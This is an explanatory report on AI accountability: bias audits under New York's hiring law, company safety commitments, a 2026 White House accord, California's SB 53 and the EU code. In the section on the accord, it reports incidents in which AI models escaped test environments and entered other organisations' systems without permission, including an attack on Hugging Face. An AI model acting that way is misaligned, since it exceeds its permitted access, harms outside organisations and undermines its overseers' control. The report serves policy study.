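Audits can even encourage companies to put effort into the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues argue that software that guesses gender can harm transgender and non-binary people even when its overall accuracy is high, so making it more accurate may not be the best use of a company's time. A company can also create one problem while trying to fix another. To try to make face recognition fairer, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces for researchers, but it used photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without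 the consent of the people in them. This compromised their privacy, which companies' principles also commonly promise to protect.

One remedy is to audit how a company works as well as what its product does. Raji and colleagues cite research on tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors examined companies' internal practices instead of only checking the documents they submitted. Those companies later paid more of the tax they owed. Auditors of a face analysis company might ask how it decides which groups and tasks to test, which could reveal a neglected task before outsiders happen to try it.

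### How New York City measures bias

Researchers chose to do the Gender Shades audit, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of certain software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use the software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The employer must also notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

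The auditor has to compare how people of different sexes and races fare by calculating each group's impact ratio, which is the group's success rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule." Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

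The ratio is also sensitive to missing information. Suppose another 20 people applied without giving their sex, and the software rejected them all. The auditor must report how many such people there were but leaves them out of the ratio, so the published figure is still 0.84. If all 20 were women, the software advanced only 42 of 120 women, or 35 percent, and including them would lower the ratio to 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. If all 20 were men, the software advanced 50 of 120 men, or about 42 percent, which is almost the same as the rate for women.

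For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison may be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men and 4 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

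### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers in the months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent).

These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached another way, such as by a person. Two employers could use the same program to score applicants, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

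An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software, have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The students could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law.

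Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published audit that reveals a large gap between groups could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. This may be why nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. If employers with bad results tend not to publish them, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

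Some employers may have relied less on software so that the law no longer covered them, which would change how they hire, possibly for the better. Others may have kept hiring the same way and only changed how they described it. A job seeker who finds no audit can't tell which of these an employer did, and neither can a researcher who sees only the employer's website.

The law puts its duties on employers, but most of them rent the software from another company. Microsoft could respond to Gender Shades by improving its own product, but an employer in New York usually can't retrain the model it uses. It can complain to its supplier or stop using the software. Even the auditor often can't see the data the supplier used.

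### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. An industry estimate is that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications, though the law does not cover all of it.

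In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios they could check this way might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to be true. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent.

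Even as published, 53 percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers will publish an unflattering result. This fits the students' finding that nearly all ratios were higher, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios for different groups.

Some audits could not have revealed bias, because their results had no clear connection to how the software treats real people. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and about one in six reports did so. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. In another, the test data produced identical success rates for every group.

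Auditors may also combine data from several employers and several kinds of job, which can hide discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first, the software advances 50 men and 30 women, and for the second, 30 men and 50 women. In each job, one sex has an impact ratio of 0.6. Across both jobs, the software advances 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring software can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

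The law sets no pass mark, but some auditors still said that tools had passed. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. As in Gujarat, companies pay the auditors who judge their products. Two of the researchers have commitments of their own as employees of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results.

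Annual audits should at least show whether software becomes fairer over time, but these reports are too incomplete and hard to compare to show whether the law has reduced discrimination, which is the most important question about it. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of these successors appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, and many didn't identify the version of the software. Employers also sometimes replaced an old audit with the new one at the same web address.

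### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

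Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. These employers had made some effort to comply, so the review showed little about those that had published nothing. The potential violations concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and could benefit from stricter enforcement.

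The city relied mainly on complaints, but job seekers had trouble making them. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer responsible for the problem. A rejected applicant may also not know that software was involved, particularly if the employer posted no notice. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were following the law.

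The department had a workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies. Checking that a report exists takes little expertise, but deciding whether the auditor chose suitable data requires someone who understands statistics. The difference between one problem and 17 suggests that the city's reviewers had not looked closely.

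In response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, check whether audits took place every year, and ask employers to demonstrate their software where appropriate. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, to research why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found.

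The department has since become more assertive. The law firm WilmerHale's November 2026 warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City*, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI plans emphasised enforcing existing laws.

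It is still unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare. Until the department makes violations costly, an employer that publishes no audit may run less risk than one that publishes an unfavourable audit. The law has led a few employers to commission audits and post notices, but there is no good evidence that it has changed the software or who gets hired.

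### When organisations give up an algorithm

Sometimes critics want an organisation to stop using a system altogether, because making it more accurate would not solve the problem. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 such campaigns, against systems ranging from chatbots to software for policing and allocating welfare. In 24 cases, an organisation had abandoned the system in at least one place. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so 60 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often such campaigns succeed.

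Large audits aimed at a particular system were highly effective where critics could carry them out. Many organisations cited the Gender Shades audit when they later suspended sales or use of face recognition. But critics often couldn't test a system used only inside an organisation, or didn't know that it existed. Pittsburgh had been trying out software to predict crime for more than a year before the public learned of it.

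Some critics found ways around this obstacle. Missouri planned to use an algorithm to decide how much home care people would receive. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that the group could estimate how the algorithm would affect them. This took far more work than testing a product on the open market, but it let the group examine a government system using data about the people it would affect.

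Publicity often mattered as much as the evidence. Oregon's human services department had spent four years testing software that assessed the risk of child maltreatment. Two weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation of the software, the department decided to stop. A US senator had also contacted the department to ask about racial bias. Given the timing, outside attention probably influenced the decision, though the department may already have had doubts.

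Private discussions were less likely to resolve a complaint. When users of the video-calling service Zoom noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, the company didn't respond until one user's post went viral, and then it invited him to a call. He came away believing Zoom was serious about fixing the problem, but the public didn't learn what Zoom had promised, so nobody else could check whether it kept its word.

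A review that a company has agreed to can also lead to changes. OpenAI, for example, widened its monitoring of its AI systems after METR's outside review in 2026.

Organisations that abandoned a system usually did so by choice. Johnson and colleagues relied on public sources, and few organisations explained their reasons, so money or shareholder pressure may have played a larger part than the record shows. An organisation may find it easy to blame public criticism when it ends a project that was already failing.

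Courts and regulators could force organisations that ignored criticism to change, but this usually took years. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received, and the state stopped using it only about three years later, after losing in court. In a similar dispute in Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Few critics of an AI product could spend that much time and money. Courts can act only if the product breaks a law, and breaking a promise in the company's principles may not be illegal.

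Some organisations repaired their systems instead. Epic sells software that American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After independent researchers found flaws in the model, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Repairs help when people object to a system's errors, but much less when they object to its purpose, as many critics of police face recognition do.

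Even abandoning a system rarely helped the people it had already affected. British exam boards replaced grades assigned by an algorithm with teachers' assessments, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm, but these were exceptions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not reconsider rejected job applications, and Oregon did not reopen child welfare investigations it had already closed.

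## Do companies keep the combined commitments they make to governments?

Governments have asked AI companies to commit to several of these structures at once, so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, an outside auditor who finds that a company skipped a test can report it to a board committee with the power to make managers run it. The White House obtained packages of promises from leading developers in 2023 and again in 2026. The 2023 package is old enough that researchers have looked for its results.

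### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to let people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward people who report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The remaining commitments were to publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

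Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded exactly as in the original text. They scored the 16 companies, giving a point only if a company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. Membership itself may explain little of this, since these companies build the kind of model the commitments were written for and probably publish more about their safety work.

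Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent. The three indicators for this commitment covered cybersecurity, detection of insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points awarded, about eight out of a possible 48.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights, since the details could help thieves. Some signatories largely don't develop models and may have had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues still thought it fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the promises were so public and most companies could say more without harming their security or business.

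A high score is also weak evidence of good conduct. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis, which made the comparison fairer but meant that companies supplied all the evidence about themselves. For example, Fortune's report that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the promised computing power could not have lowered the company's score. The commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" doesn't specify whether an empowered team has a large budget, a veto over releases or a manager who listens, and a company can easily publish a description of a team that has none of these.

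The scores can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The researchers' automated search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it that March, so it was already doing this when it promised the White House it would. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they changed because of it.

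Most of the indicators are on procedures and publications, with a few on products, such as the one for watermarks on generated images. None measures whether a company delayed or cancelled a release because of what its red-teamers found, so a company could score 100 percent without ever changing a decision.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on how the White House designed the commitments. It often worded them vaguely, gave the same list to companies with very different businesses, and created no mechanism to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that each future commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and let the public check the results.

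### What the safety frameworks promise

Governments obtained a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Twenty companies eventually made this commitment. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the commitments in each of those 12 documents on 65 criteria. The criteria cover how the company identifies and measures risks, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

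A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. For instance, if one company promised a risk officer and another promised an internal audit, this imaginary company would promise both. The table shows the scores in each area.

| Area | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
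| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The difference is largest in governance, which covers risk officers, auditors and boards. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI, but banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. Even so, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

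A company may do more or less than its framework says. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present in the document and did not check whether the company kept it. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all have internal audit departments, so a score of zero can mean that the framework gives the auditors no part in AI safety, or that it doesn't mention them.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are strict. The team, most of whom worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, adapted the criteria from a proposal by some of its own members. That proposal draws on practices that industries such as nuclear power and aviation developed over many years and after many accidents. Another team might have given different scores, but Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 judgements so that readers could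 dispute them.

Their findings about wording depend less on the choice of scoring criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. An auditor can't catch a company breaking a promise to "consider" a pause, since almost any conduct is consistent with it. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured the risk from their models relative to their competitors' models, which could allow standards to fall across the whole industry.

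Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic, the highest scorer, also weakened its commitments by dropping its unconditional promise to pause, but it published its reasons. A framework's score is therefore a poor guide to how long its promises will last.

### The accord of September 2026

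On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The accord, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four "layers of controls and audits". These layers combine most of the structures researchers have recommended for holding companies to their word. The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*,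 a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | A timetable by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum has to be |
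| Internal team | To empower a team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | The team's budget, and whether it can delay a release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they may see, and when they must finish |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | The company "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What makes a director independent |

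Companies must hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards have to be in place, so the auditor may have nothing definite to check at first. This order could also help if the auditor points out that a draft standard is too weak. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies face no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet every December deadline through procedural changes alone, by appointing people and publishing a timetable.

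The accord's test is whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block the ten best-known ways of getting a model to help with a cyberattack. If the filter blocks all ten, it operates as intended, even if an attacker can easily find an eleventh. An internal auditor of the kind Gomez and colleagues describe would also check whether the filter's design could achieve its purpose. Outside auditors could check this too under the accord, but a company that wanted a favourable report could hire them to check only whether the filter operates as intended.

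The first layer's requirement that companies ensure their models don't hack into other systems is much easier to test, because a model either has done so or hasn't. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording to incidents that the companies had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments. If the signatories keep disclosing such incidents, the public can see whether they become rarer, although closer monitoring may lead a company to report more of them.

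The accord's most promising feature is the connection between its layers. An internal team with security concerns reports to a committee of independent directors, so executives can't simply ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Under the accord, the committee still has to be willing to overrule executives, which may be difficult at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

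None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model or to publish the auditor's findings, so the accord follows only some of the advice Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 pledges. Its later deadlines let journalists check whether each company has hired an auditor. But if the auditor's report goes only to the board committee, outsiders won't know whether the auditor found serious problems or whether anyone fixed them.

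### Arguments over the accord

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, partly because outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. Outsiders do struggle, as most evaluators' limited access in 2025 shows. But the accord itself relies on outside auditors, and a regulator could hire people with the same skills.

Zuckerberg made a more modest case for the accord. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he said it should give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and that it was a start the whole industry could agree on. An advantage of voluntary commitments is that companies can adopt them within weeks, try different methods, and drop those that don't work, whereas a law might fix a poor method in place for years. The accord's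 signatories also commit to meeting regularly and updating their standards, and they acknowledge that lawmakers may eventually want to make its measures compulsory.

The 2023 commitments were also supposed to be a first step. Companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but more than three years later Congress has not passed any. Duball reports that the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said advances in the technology had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A company that expects no law to follow has less reason to use the accord to prepare for one.

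Critics think voluntary promises leave the companies' incentives unchanged. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing.

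Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but did not present it as a solution. He said AI posed "very real risks" and that ways to deal with them were still under discussion.

Several critics of the accord's details earn their living from audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both keep the promise to hire an auditor even if one audit was far more rigorous than the other. The accord doesn't specify who may carry out an audit, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor could approve controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the company, and reports that state what they left out.

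Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and certified Anthropic's management system. Rules that favoured accredited auditors would bring Schellman business and could exclude small research groups that know more about dangerous models. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor openly gives a commercial reason for such rules, which is that they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The accounting firm EY, which published advice for directors in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), also sells audits and risk consulting.

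Their interest doesn't make them wrong, since the pollution auditors in Gujarat undercut honest audits just as the commentary describes. But audit firms have little reason to propose the reform that worked there, in which someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Desai's proposals would still let the AI company choose its auditor.

Desai also argues that AI audits need two kinds of expertise that few people combine. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how someone might attack them, and professional auditors know how to check records and management. Professional bodies have started to combine the two. In a new service Desai describes, the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC pair a standard examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. This would suit fast-changing products better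 than an annual audit.

### What California's law requires

SB 53 turns some of the same promises into legal duties for the largest frontier developers. A company must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it will apply, and how it reviews both before a release. The framework must also describe how the company protects its model weights, uses outside assessors, and makes sure its staff follow the rules. It covers models that only the company's employees use, which most product audits would miss.

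The company must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses one of the complaints in Stelling and colleagues' study, that companies weakened their commitments without explaining why. Companies can still weaken them, though. Under this rule, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause as long as it published a justification.

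Before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders were involved. A company that involved no outsiders can comply by saying so. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

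SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. These rules could give the White House accord some legal force. If a company falsely announced that an auditor had found its safeguards against biological weapons effective, California might be able to sue, even though the accord has no penalties.

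Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation, less than the stock OpenAI gives its average employee. A single fine would do little to deter a company that stood to gain billions from an early release, though a lawsuit can also force the company to hand over documents and embarrass it in front of customers.

The rule that a company must follow its own framework gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the more precisely a company describes what it will do, the easier it is to prove that it did something else. A company that promises to test every model on a named set of hacking tasks takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate" tests does not. Stelling and colleagues noted in December 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation, and vague frameworks will make that harder to establish.

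### What the European code adds

The EU deals with this problem by setting some of the content itself. Its AI Act is binding. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code sets out the same kinds of internal oversight as the accord, but in more detail. For example, it separates the executive who monitors a risk from the one responsible for managing it. Companies must also send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, so an official outside the company can compare the reports with the framework.

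It also requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model before its release, unless the company can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. A company that looks early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible because there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives companies less reason to help more of them enter the field.

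The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | White House accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act, for companies that sign the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Required, with no standard for who does it | The company must describe its approach but need not hire anyone | Required before release, with exceptions |
| Who receives the results | The company's board committee | The public, in a summary that may leave out secrets | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary |
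| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Even a very large company would notice a fine of that size, so the code's requirements matter more than their cautious language suggests.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex the following month. A court would have to interpret the wording of OpenAI's promises before it could decide whether the company had broken the law.

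The lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face may test the rules more thoroughly. OpenAI faces a case from the California attorney general and a class action. According to Duball, the class-action plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. Because both cases began with an incident the public already knew about, they will reveal less about whether California can detect a company that quietly skips a promised test and has no accident.

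The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether the threat of a fine has changed any company's decisions. But the AI Office receives the reports needed to find out, including reports on models that a company delayed or modified after an outside evaluation.
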